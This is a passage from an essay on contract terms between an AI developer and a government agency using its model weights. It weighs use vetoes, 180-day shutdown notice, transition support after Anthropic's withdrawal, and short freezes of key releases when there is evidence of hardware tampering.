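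The most persuasive argument against a veto over use is practical. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leadership had suggested the department could phone in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. No commander could plan around having to phone a company. Britain and the United States accepted vetoes over the Thor missiles, but both were governments, and those vetoes applied to starting a nuclear war, which was meant never to happen, whereas an agency uses its model every day.

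In this design, the developer can refuse any new copy, machine or software outright, but it must give 180 days' notice before switching off machines it has already approved. The department gave itself the same amount of time to remove Claude from its systems. During its withdrawal, Anthropic offered models and engineering support at nominal cost for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. A contract should require this support so that it doesn't depend on goodwill after a dispute.

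Six months is far too long to wait if someone finds an interposer in a server. The contract should let any party freeze key releases for a few days on physical evidence of tampering, and require the developer and the agency to agree to any longer freeze. The risk of the developer abusing the freeze is small, because it would have to fabricate evidence that the agency's staff could inspect.

Under these terms, a developer that came to object to the agency's use of R7 would have to tolerate it for six more months. A developer that can't accept this should keep custody of its weights and offer the agency only a hosted service, which the developer can end at any time.
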